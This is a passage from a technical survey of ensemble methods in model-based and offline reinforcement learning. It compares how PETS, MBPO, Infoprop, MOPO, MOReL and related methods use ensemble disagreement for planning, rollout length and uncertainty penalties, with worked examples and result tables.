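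On D4RL's locomotion tasks the differences were smaller. MSG was about level with other leading methods, and it did about as well with 4 members as with 64. With four members, the shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. The evidence on the shared minimum is less clear, because Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it as level with MSG in one place and well below it in another. With 64 members, its performance dropped considerably on 7 of the 12 datasets. They suggest that good uncertainty estimates matter less on these datasets because the data are so close to demonstrations of the task.

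### Ensembles that share layers

Training 64 separate networks ran at 11 per cent of the speed of training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three faster designs, each with 64 members. A multi-head ensemble shares every layer except the last, and it ran at 88 per cent of the speed of a single network. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several copies of the input at once and returns one prediction per member. It ran at 61 per cent. A batch ensemble shares its weight matrices, but each member rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer with its own factors. It ran at 29 per cent.

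All three kept separate targets. They were competitive on the locomotion tasks, where the batch ensemble did best, but failed in the mazes with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. One likely reason is that members with shared layers generalise alike, so their leftover random parts are too similar and separate targets have little disagreement to pass back. Bootstrapped DQN also shares layers, but new experience can correct its heads. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to reduce computation, combining ideas from the second and third of the three designs.

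### The case for sharing

Shared targets became popular because they reduce overestimation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and a Q-function estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average. A member that uses its own highest estimate in its target passes most of that error back to the earlier state, and the same happens one step further back. Every member errs in the same direction, so their disagreement does not reveal the error. Taking the minimum over two or more critics counteracts the bias, because the result is high only when every critic's estimate is high.

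MSG instead counters the overestimation bias by training its policy to maximise a lower bound computed from all members, so the policy doesn't just follow one member's largest error. Suppose three of four members agree about an action and the fourth overestimates it by $x$. The mean rises by $0.25x$ and the standard deviation by $0.43x$, so with $\beta = -4$ the lower bound falls by about $1.5x$ and the policy avoids the action. This protects the agent from the error but may make it reject a good action because one network is unstable. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried a hybrid on the line task, in which each member consists of two subnetworks and uses the smaller of their two values. This limits overestimation within each member while keeping the members independent.

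The other argument for sharing a target is stability. An unusual estimate from one member then has less influence on that member's own next target, so it is less likely to reinforce itself. Target networks also help, because without them each update to a Q-function can shift the target it is training towards. MSG uses target networks too, so stability does not require a shared target.

Recent offline methods still share targets across critics. *GEM* (2026) trains every critic towards the same target and uses the minimum over critics wherever it needs a single value. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) compares two shared targets, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes both the second critic and the target network from two strong offline methods. Both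 methods got worse, ReBRAC more so. This supports using the two components together, but it doesn't show whether critics should share a target, because the experiment never gave them separate ones.

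## Ensembles of learned dynamics models

An ensemble of dynamics models passes uncertainty forwards in time, whereas a value ensemble passes it backwards, from later states to earlier ones, through its TD targets. The agent starts a rollout at a real state and repeatedly feeds each predicted next state back into the model, so a small disagreement between members can grow with every step. PETS (2018) and MBPO (2019) set the pattern that most later work follows. Whether their rollouts count as samples from a posterior depends on when the agent switches from one member to another.

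### How PETS works

Before 2018, agents that planned with a neural dynamics model learned quickly but ultimately performed worse than model-free agents, which learn values or policies directly. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, attributed this partly to overfitting. A large network trained on few transitions fits them closely but predicts badly a few steps ahead. To address this, they proposed PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling).

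Each network in PETS takes a state and an action and predicts the change in the state. For each component of the state it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, which for one component with observed change $y$ is, up to constants,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

The first term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The second term stops the network from always predicting a large variance. If the typical error is 0.1, the loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0.1$, where it equals −3.6. It rises to −3.0 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and to −2.0 at $\sigma = 0.05$, so overconfidence raises the loss more than underconfidence by the same factor.

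This loss acts only where there are data. At unfamiliar states the predicted variance can take any value, and Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or explode, which ruined the plans. They therefore limit the log variance $\ell$ with two smooth bounds, applied one after the other:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell_{\max} - \log\left(1+e^{\ell_{\max}-\ell}\right), \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell_{\min} + \log\left(1+e^{\ell-\ell_{\min}}\right).$$

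The network also learns the bounds on its variance, and a small penalty keeps them close to the range of variances in the training data. Disagreement among five networks measures ignorance, which the bounded variance still does not. Each network is trained on its own bootstrap resample of all the transitions recorded so far, which leaves out about 37 per cent of them. The networks have no anchors or prior functions, so they differ only through resampling and the randomness of training.

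PETS has no policy network. It chooses each action by planning, in the following way:

1. It draws several hundred candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. To score a sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to an ensemble member. At every step, a particle moves to a random draw from its member's predicted Gaussian. The score is the total reward, averaged over the particles.
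3. It refits the Gaussian to the best sequences and draws again. This is the cross-entropy method.
4. After a few rounds it carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the real next state, and starts planning again.

Replanning at every step limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because each new plan starts from the state the agent actually reached. In a test on half-cheetah that used the true simulator as the model, the cross-entropy method with five rounds of 500 candidates did much better than sampling 2,500 random action sequences. After each episode, PETS adds the new transitions to its data and retrains the ensemble.

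The planner maximises the average over particles, so disagreement between models adds neither a bonus nor a penalty. Chua and colleagues left exploration guided by disagreement to future work.

### Results and ablations

The four MuJoCo test tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-joint arm, and running with the half-cheetah. On all four, PETS matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 episodes. On half-cheetah it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the most data-efficient model-free method in the comparison. The published curves show the best reward so far in each run, which hides any later drop. A Gaussian process model did slightly better on the cart, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of transitions, and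 Chua and colleagues could not run it on the larger tasks.

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, they removed the predicted variance, the ensemble, or both.

| Dynamics model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks with a variance | yes | yes | 1 |
| One network with a variance | yes | no | 2 |
| Ensemble of networks without a variance | no | yes | 3 |
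| One network without a variance | no | no | 4 |

The full model did best on every task except the cart. A single network that predicted a variance beat an ensemble that did not, which is surprising because MuJoCo is deterministic and these tasks contain no noise. A likely explanation is that the predicted variance absorbs the network's own errors, so training does not force the network to fit every transition exactly. If so, the "aleatoric" term in these experiments is partly model error, and the two kinds of uncertainty are less cleanly separated than the formulas imply. When Chua and colleagues added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20 per cent of the permitted range, the networks that predicted a variance performed better and more consistently.

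How uncertainty was propagated through the rollout mattered much less than the choice of model. Propagating only the ensemble's mean prediction, without particles, worked nearly as well. Replacing the particles at each step with a single fitted Gaussian worked on the cart but was unreliable on half-cheetah. Particles did help when the planning horizon was too long, because they had spread out so far by the later steps that the actions there made little difference to the score, so those actions had little influence on planning. A deterministic model lacks this protection, and its performance fell as the horizon grew.

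### One member per rollout or a new one at each step

PETS comes in two versions. In one, a particle keeps the same ensemble member for the whole rollout, so its trajectory follows a single learned dynamics model. In the other, it draws a new member at every step, so its trajectory can mix predictions from several models.

Suppose a robot stands at position 0, and an ensemble has two deterministic members, one predicting a drift of +1 per step and the other a drift of −1. If each particle keeps its member for ten steps, half the particles end at +10 and half at −10, so the variance is 100. If each particle draws a new member at every step, its position is the sum of ten independent steps of ±1, so the variance is 10. The average position is 0 in both cases, but the variance grows with the square of the number of steps in the first and linearly in the second.

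A posterior requires the first reading. It describes uncertainty about one environment that stays the same throughout the episode, so the probability of a whole trajectory is an average over environments:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T) = \int p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Keeping one member per particle samples from this formula, with the members standing in for draws of $\theta$. Drawing a new member at each step moves the integral inside the product, which describes a world whose laws change at random from one step to the next. Applying Bayes' rule during the rollout also shows the error. Once the robot has moved by +1, the second member is ruled out and the next step must also be +1, but redrawing ignores that evidence.

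The difference can change a decision. If there is a cliff 8 metres away on each side, a robot that stands still for ten steps is certain to go over one of them under the first reading. Under the second, it has about a 2 per cent chance of ending up at least 8 metres from the start. The example exaggerates the difference because each member errs in the same direction at every step. When a member's errors change sign from state to state, they partly cancel, and the two readings give closer results.

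Chua and colleagues point out that keeping members fixed also lets an agent separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole rollout. The average variance among particles that share a member is aleatoric, and the variance between the members' averages is epistemic. In the drift example, the aleatoric variance is 0 and the epistemic variance is 100. If members are redrawn during the rollout, the agent can't make this split, because each particle no longer belongs to a single hypothesis.

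*Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that randomly redrawing the ensemble member keeps a policy from exploiting the errors of one particular member. When the agent in that work could choose the member itself, it tended to choose those whose predictions were furthest from the average. *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency* (2023), on controlling systems described by partial differential equations, found no significant difference between redrawing members during a rollout and keeping one throughout. It kept one because its networks have a memory, and redrawing would have meant running all of them at every step.

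### MBPO and short rollouts

PETS is slow because it plans again at every decision. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses the same kind of ensemble to generate training data for a policy. MBPO picks a real state from the replay buffer, simulates $k$ steps from there under the current policy, and adds the simulated transitions to a second buffer. It then trains the policy on that buffer with SAC. For each real step, MBPO runs 400 short rollouts and, depending on the task, 20 to 40 policy updates. It draws a random ensemble member at every simulated step, so it uses the second reading.

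Starting from real states means that a rollout need not last as long as the task. Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between the policy's return in the simulated data and its true return. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error per step under the current policy. With rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the bound simplifies to

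$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right].$$

One more step reduces the first term in the brackets by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and increases the second by $\epsilon_m$. Longer rollouts therefore improve the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model error of nine tenths of the policy shift, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error exceeds the policy shift, the best length is zero. An earlier version of the bound used a worst-case assumption about how the model generalises to a new policy, and under that version the best length was always zero. Janner and colleagues measured the generalisation instead and found that it improved with more data, which justifies short rollouts.

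On the four-legged Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC after 3 million, while PETS did poorly. The model was essential, because giving SAC as many updates without simulated data sped it up only slightly. On the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

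MBPO kept much of its benefit with single-step rollouts, so its success is limited evidence about ensembles as posteriors. The distribution after one step is identical whether a rollout keeps the same ensemble member throughout or redraws one at each step. An agent that simulates only one step at a time is therefore unaffected by how the members' predictions diverge over longer rollouts.

MBPO's code also trains more ensemble members than it uses, a step that *Towards Tractable Optimism* noted is not described in the MBPO paper. The usual setting, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) follows, is to train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) trains 30 and keeps 20.

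This resembles Bayes' rule, which also favours models that predict the data well, but Bayes' rule would favour them far more strongly. If one network's log-likelihood is worse than another's by 0.01 per transition, then over 1,000 transitions the better network is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. Nearly all the weight would go to one member, and the disagreement would vanish. Keeping five networks with equal weights is better understood as a way to discard those that trained badly.

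### Stopping where members disagree

A fixed rollout length is too long at some states and too short at others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) introduced MACURA, a modification of MBPO that estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the length of each rollout, up to ten steps.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that redrawing members also makes the rollouts too random. They were comparing the rollouts with the real environment, so their argument is consistent with the drift example, where redrawing gave the smaller variance. If the true drift is +1 without noise, the real variance after ten steps is 0, while redrawing gives 10. A policy trained on such data learns to cope with random variation that does not occur under either hypothesis.

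Their method, Infoprop, removes this extra randomness. For the three box-pushing models in the background section, the noise variance was 0.010 and the disagreement variance 0.027, so a draw from a random member has variance 0.037. Infoprop treats that draw as a noisy observation of the true next state. It moves the draw towards the members' average, keeping $0.010/0.037 = 27$ per cent of its distance from that average, and then adds fresh noise with variance 0.0073. The result has variance $0.27^2\times 0.037 + 0.0073 = 0.010$, which equals the noise variance alone.

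Infoprop also computes how much information about the true next state is lost because of the disagreement. It stops a rollout when the information loss in one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on real data, or when the accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. The second rule catches rollouts in which no single step exceeds the first threshold but the losses add up.

On the hopper, Infoprop's simulated states stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's spread widely after 11 steps. Agents trained with Infoprop matched or outperformed MACURA on most tasks and clearly outperformed MBPO. On the humanoid, learning was unstable, probably because the value networks overfitted. Infoprop assumes that the members' average is unbiased. This assumption fails in the drift example, where the average is no drift, no matter which member is correct.

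*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) makes a trained MBPO agent more robust without further training. At each decision, the agent plans with its existing ensemble while an adversary shifts each predicted state to the lowest-value point within a small radius. A stopping rule ends the rollout when the largest distance between any two members' predictions passes a threshold. This method improved performance on a hopper with altered mass or friction and on a robot arm with altered damping or gearing. On the arm, the same planner without the stopping rule did worse than the original policy. The thresholds were tuned by hand to 5.0 for the hopper and 0.05 for the arm, which suggests that these distances have no common scale across tasks.

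*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses disagreement while training the dynamics model itself. The network has five prediction heads on a shared recurrent base and learns by predicting up to 32 steps ahead from its own outputs. Early in training, predictions further into the rollout are useless, so the method ends the rollout once the heads disagree too much. The table gives results for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, in simulation.

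| Training rollouts | Total rollout steps | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Always 8 steps | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

Stopping by disagreement saved 72 per cent of the computation, but simply using 8 steps saved 66 per cent and had lower error over 32 steps. The advantage is clearer in long predictions, which matter when a policy trains inside the model. Each head trains on its own bootstrap resample during a warm-up phase, but omitting this phase gave the same accuracy.

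### More Bayesian ensembles inside PETS

If ensemble members are meant to represent posterior draws, a better approximation of the posterior might give better plans. In 2018, *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* tested this with anchored ensembles, using an agent similar to PETS that had to swing up a pole while noise disturbed the state. Anchored and plain ensembles did about equally well at the lowest noise level, and anchored ensembles held up best as the noise increased.

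Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, replaced the ensemble in PETS with several particle methods. The "particles" here are the networks themselves, and they train together. In Kaur's own method, ERGD, network $i$ of $n$ moves in the direction

$$\frac1n\sum_{j}\Big[k(\theta_i,\theta_j)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(\theta_j\mid\mathcal D) - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)\Big],$$

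where $k$ is large for similar networks and small for different ones. The first term pulls the networks towards weights with high posterior probability. The second pushes similar networks apart, so that they do not all settle on the same solution. With $\beta = 1$ this is Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), an established method. ERGD starts with a larger $\beta$ and lowers it to 1. In the other methods, each network follows only its own posterior gradient, plus a repulsion term that differs from method to method.

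All the ensembles had five members. The table shows the average reward per episode, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training method | Cart-pole | Pusher | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 195.7 ± 0.7 | −69.0 ± 1.0 | 5,394 ± 1,441 |
| SVGD | 197.3 ± 2.1 | −53.3 ± 1.3 | 3,600 ± 293 |
| kde-WGD | 196.9 ± 0.3 | −45.4 ± 3.2 | 5,179 ± 644 |
| sse-WGD | 196.5 ± 1.0 | −50.8 ± 2.3 | 4,985 ± 808 |
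| ERGD | 196.9 ± 0.5 | −49.5 ± 0.6 | 6,185 ± 908 |
| s-ERGD | 196.0 ± 0.6 | −62.1 ± 9.4 | 4,449 ± 441 |

On the cart, all the methods score about the same. On the pusher, all five particle methods beat the plain ensemble, most of them by a wide margin. On half-cheetah, only ERGD has a higher average than the plain ensemble, and its lead of about 800 is smaller than the plain ensemble's variation between runs. Kaur ran only two trials per method on the pusher and half-cheetah and three on the cart, so the half-cheetah ranking means little. The pusher result is worth replicating with more trials, but that would still leave open whether the gain comes from a better approximate posterior, since rewards do not measure how closely the ensemble members match the true posterior.

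*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPETS, which adds variety through dropout, the random switching off of parts of each ensemble member. It also trains the networks on two-step predictions. In its rollouts, DPETS filters out the aleatoric noise and keeps the epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of what Infoprop does. This is because DPETS uses rollouts to compare plans and needs a measure of how far its model can be trusted, while Infoprop uses them to produce training data that should look like the real environment. DPETS beat PETS and related methods on MuJoCo tasks with added disturbances, and on a real robot arm it had more than twice their average return.

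### Following the ensemble's average

Some recent systems keep the ensemble from PETS but drop the particles. *Precision at Speed* (2026) controls a hydraulic excavator, whose joints respond to commands with a delay. Its networks therefore take a short history of positions, velocities and commands as input, and they train on multi-step rollouts. The planner uses only the ensemble's average prediction, which takes less computation and fits Chua and colleagues' finding that particles added little.

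*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also simulates short rollouts from real states using the ensemble's average prediction. It learns from fixed datasets that cover several related tasks. At each step, it measures the model's uncertainty as the variance among the members' predictions, averaged over all components of the state and the reward.

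In the drift example, a rollout that follows the average stays at 0, a path that neither member predicts. The recorded variance is 1 at each step and adds up to 10 over ten steps, the same as with redrawn members and a tenth of the variance under the posterior reading. It shows where the members disagree about the next step, but not how far apart their predictions would have drifted by that point. The gap is smaller over the short rollouts that these systems use, and an agent that learns from fixed data can subtract a tuned multiple of the recorded variance from the reward.

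## Disagreement as a penalty when learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot check its dynamics model against the environment, so it needs another way to keep its policy away from the model's mistakes. It usually does this by lowering the simulated reward where the model is uncertain. The penalized return is provably a lower bound on the real return if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error. Because that error is unknown, practical algorithms set the penalty to an ensemble statistic multiplied by a tuned weight.

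### Model exploitation

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a road and a shortcut across a frozen pond. The road leads to a state worth 6. The far side of the pond is worth 10, and falling through the ice is worth 0. The robot's dataset contains many trips by road and few across the pond. Its learned model gives the ice a 90 per cent chance of holding, but the real chance is 50 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts a return of 8.1 for the pond and 5.4 for the road, so a policy trained in the model crosses the pond, where its real return is 4.5.

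If the model had underestimated the return from taking the ice, the robot would have taken the road and earned exactly what the model predicted. Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, so it favours policies that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it happens even if the model's errors average zero over all policies.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies inside a learned model without any safeguard. On the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Before that, the policies often did as well as the best model-free offline methods of the time, so the models were useful until training began to exploit their errors.

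### The MOPO bound

In the same month, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked out in *MOPO* how large a penalty has to be. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat T$ the learned ones, and suppose the reward $r(s,a)$ is known. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the true environment, $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its return in the model, and $V^\pi$ its true value function.

Now let $W_j$ be the return when the first $j$ transitions come from the model and all later ones from the true environment. Then $W_0 = \eta(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows $W_j$ approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in one transition, the one that follows state $s_j$ and action $a_j$. After it, both continue in the true environment, where the next state is worth $V^\pi(s')$. Therefore

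$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb E_{s'\sim T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}$ averages over rollouts of $\pi$ in the model. Adding up these differences for all $j$ gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At the pond, $G = 9 - 5 = 4$ for the single uncertain step, and $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, which matches the gap between 8.1 and 4.5.

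The agent cannot compute $G$, which depends on the true value function and the true dynamics. It can use an upper bound of the form $|G| \le c\,d(\hat T, T)$, where $d$ is a distance between the learned and true distributions of the next state. One choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $c$ can be that upper limit. (Yu and colleagues use the same constant for rewards of either sign, where it should be twice as large.)

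Suppose finally that some function $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than $d$. With $\lambda = \gamma c$,

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side involves only simulated states, so the agent can maximise it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. At the pond, values lie between 0 and 10 and the total variation distance is 0.4. The penalty is therefore $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.4 = 3.6$, which lowers the predicted return to its true value of 4.5, so the robot takes the road.

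The bound also limits how much the agent loses by being cautious. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the simulated rollouts of $\pi$. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

One $\lambda\epsilon_u$ term is the penalty on $\pi$, and the other allows for the model underestimating $\pi$'s return. For the policy that collected the data, $\epsilon_u$ should be small, so the agent should do at least about as well as that policy.

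With total variation, however, the bound is useless on the MuJoCo benchmarks. MuJoCo is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point. A Gaussian prediction always has a total variation distance of 1 from a point, so the penalty would be the same everywhere. Yu and colleagues also give a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which for deterministic predictions is the distance between the predicted and the true next state. In that version, $c$ is the steepest slope of the value function, which they concede is generally impossible to verify.

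### What the algorithm uses instead

The MOPO algorithm largely follows MBPO, with the same kind of ensemble and short rollouts, but it changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F ,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix that member $i$ predicts, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The default penalty is therefore the noise that the members predict. Later work such as *UNIQ* (2026) describes it as disagreement, which was in fact a variant that Yu and colleagues tested separately.

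Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty has no theoretical guarantee. For the guarantee to survive, the following would have to hold:

- The penalty $\lambda u$ must cover the effect of the model's error, $\gamma G$, at least on average over the rollouts of the policy that training ends with. Accuracy on the dataset is not enough, because that policy may visit other states. Nor is a correct ranking of states, because the bound depends on the size of the penalty.
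- The weight $\lambda$ must come from a known limit on the value function. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. An agent that has only a fixed dataset cannot choose its settings this way.
- If the agent also learns the reward function, $u$ must cover errors in the predicted reward.
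- Training must find a nearly optimal policy for the penalised model. The benchmark rollouts last at most five steps, so everything later depends on a learned Q-function, which can itself be too high.

The first condition can fail in the pond example. Suppose three ensemble members put the chance of the ice holding at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Their standard deviation is 0.041, so the theoretical weight of 9 gives a penalty of only 0.37. Crossing the pond still appears to be worth 7.7, so the robot crosses and falls through half the time. It would take the road if the weight were above 66, but nothing in the dataset indicates that the weight should be that large.

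### Halting at unfamiliar states

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones instead of subtracting a graded penalty. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward and lead to the next state the model predicts.

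In the theory, a pair counts as known only if the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. With rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa = R_{\max}$ and a known starting distribution, the return in this pessimistic model exceeds the true return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

This condition is demanding. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, no return can exceed 100, but the bound is $19{,}800\,\alpha$. Keeping the excess below 1 would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

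Caution can also lower the agent's return, by an amount that depends on when the best policy first enters the unknown region. If $\tau$ is the time of that first entry, then with unlimited data the agent's expected return is at most $2R_{\max}\,\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]/(1-\gamma)$ below the best policy's. In the same example, this bound is 73 for $\tau = 100$ and 1.3 for $\tau = 500$. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

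The practical version makes a substitution much like MOPO's. It trains four networks with different starting weights and data orders, and labels a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. In the experiments, the return in the pessimistic model was never much higher than the return in the real environment.

Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. With a weight of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the penalty reduces the reward for a risky step by 1. Under MOReL, with the same discount factor and reward limits as before, that step could reduce the agent's return by almost 200, because it can replace a future return of up to 100 with the −100 from staying in HALT forever.

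On twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. This does not show that halting is better, because the two teams used different versions of the datasets and MOReL's agent also received the robot's forward velocity (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024, *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

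### The penalties on one example

In the earlier example, three dynamics models predicted that a box would move by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. Here, their predicted standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives the main penalties for these predictions, and for a second case in which all three models predict 1.2 metres with the same standard deviations.

| Penalty | Formula for one component | Members disagree | Members agree |
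|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | $\max_i \sigma_i$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j}\lvert\mu_i-\mu_j\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the means | $\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}$ | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | $\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\tfrac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}$ | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The largest predicted standard deviation does not depend on the members' means, so it stays the same when they start to agree. The pairwise difference leaves out the predicted noise. The ensemble standard deviation includes both the spread of the means and the predicted noise, so in a noisy environment it would keep penalising randomness that more data cannot remove. Taken literally, MOPO's formula gives the largest *variance*, 0.04 here, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a standard deviation.

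A weight tuned for one formula therefore does not suit another. The largest pairwise difference also grows with the size of the ensemble. For Gaussian draws, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 5.0 with a hundred, even though the underlying uncertainty is the same.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such statistics, each used in place of the distance in the theory. They also found that longer rollouts with larger penalties usually improved on the settings then in use, which suggests that the early comparisons depended heavily on tuning.

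### Estimated penalties against the true error

Yu and colleagues could compute the model's true error on some tasks, because the simulator gives the correct next state. They compared using this error as the penalty with using the estimated penalties and using no penalty. The "mixed" datasets contain everything an agent experienced during part of its training. In the other two tasks, the goal differs from the one the agent was trained on when the data was collected. A cheetah that had learned to run must also jump, and a four-legged ant that had learned to run straight ahead must run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns over six runs, with standard deviations.

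| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed | Walker, mixed | Cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Predicted variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

The penalties clearly helped on the ant task. They probably helped on the jumping task too, but the runs without a penalty varied enormously, and plain MBPO, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971 on it. Penalizing disagreement worked no better than penalizing predicted variance on the mixed datasets and somewhat worse on the new tasks.

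On the half-cheetah task, penalising the true error gained 575 points over no penalty, while penalising disagreement gained 40 and penalising predicted variance gained nothing. These results do not support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that their uncertainty estimate was successful, which they based on the true error giving only slightly better results. On the jumping task, predicted variance did slightly better than the true error, so a penalty can work well without matching the error closely. Two tasks are too few to show how accurate a penalty needs to be.

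A penalty also cannot make up for information missing from the data. When the ant had to run at 90 degrees to its original direction, MOPO's average return was −503, although the best episode in the data had a return of 839.

### One model instead of several

If the environment is deterministic, any prediction error comes from the model, so a single network that predicts its own error accurately would be enough. Benechehab and colleagues tested this with an autoregressive model, which predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each conditioned on those already predicted. This helps when components depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of a joint angle do, because ordinary Gaussian networks treat them as independent.

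They trained MOPO agents on the hopper using this model, a single ordinary network, and an ensemble. For single models the penalty was the predicted standard deviation, and for the ensemble they chose the best of three formulas. The scores are averages over three runs, with 90 per cent intervals.

| Dataset | Autoregressive model | Single ordinary network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3 ± 0.4 | 17.5 ± 8.0 | 32.0 ± 0.2 |
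| Medium | 67.0 ± 5.1 | 33.1 ± 4.8 | 14.1 ± 10.8 |
| Medium-replay | 70.6 ± 19.9 | 33.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 12.9 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 ± 20.4 | not tested | 32.1 ± 0.5 |

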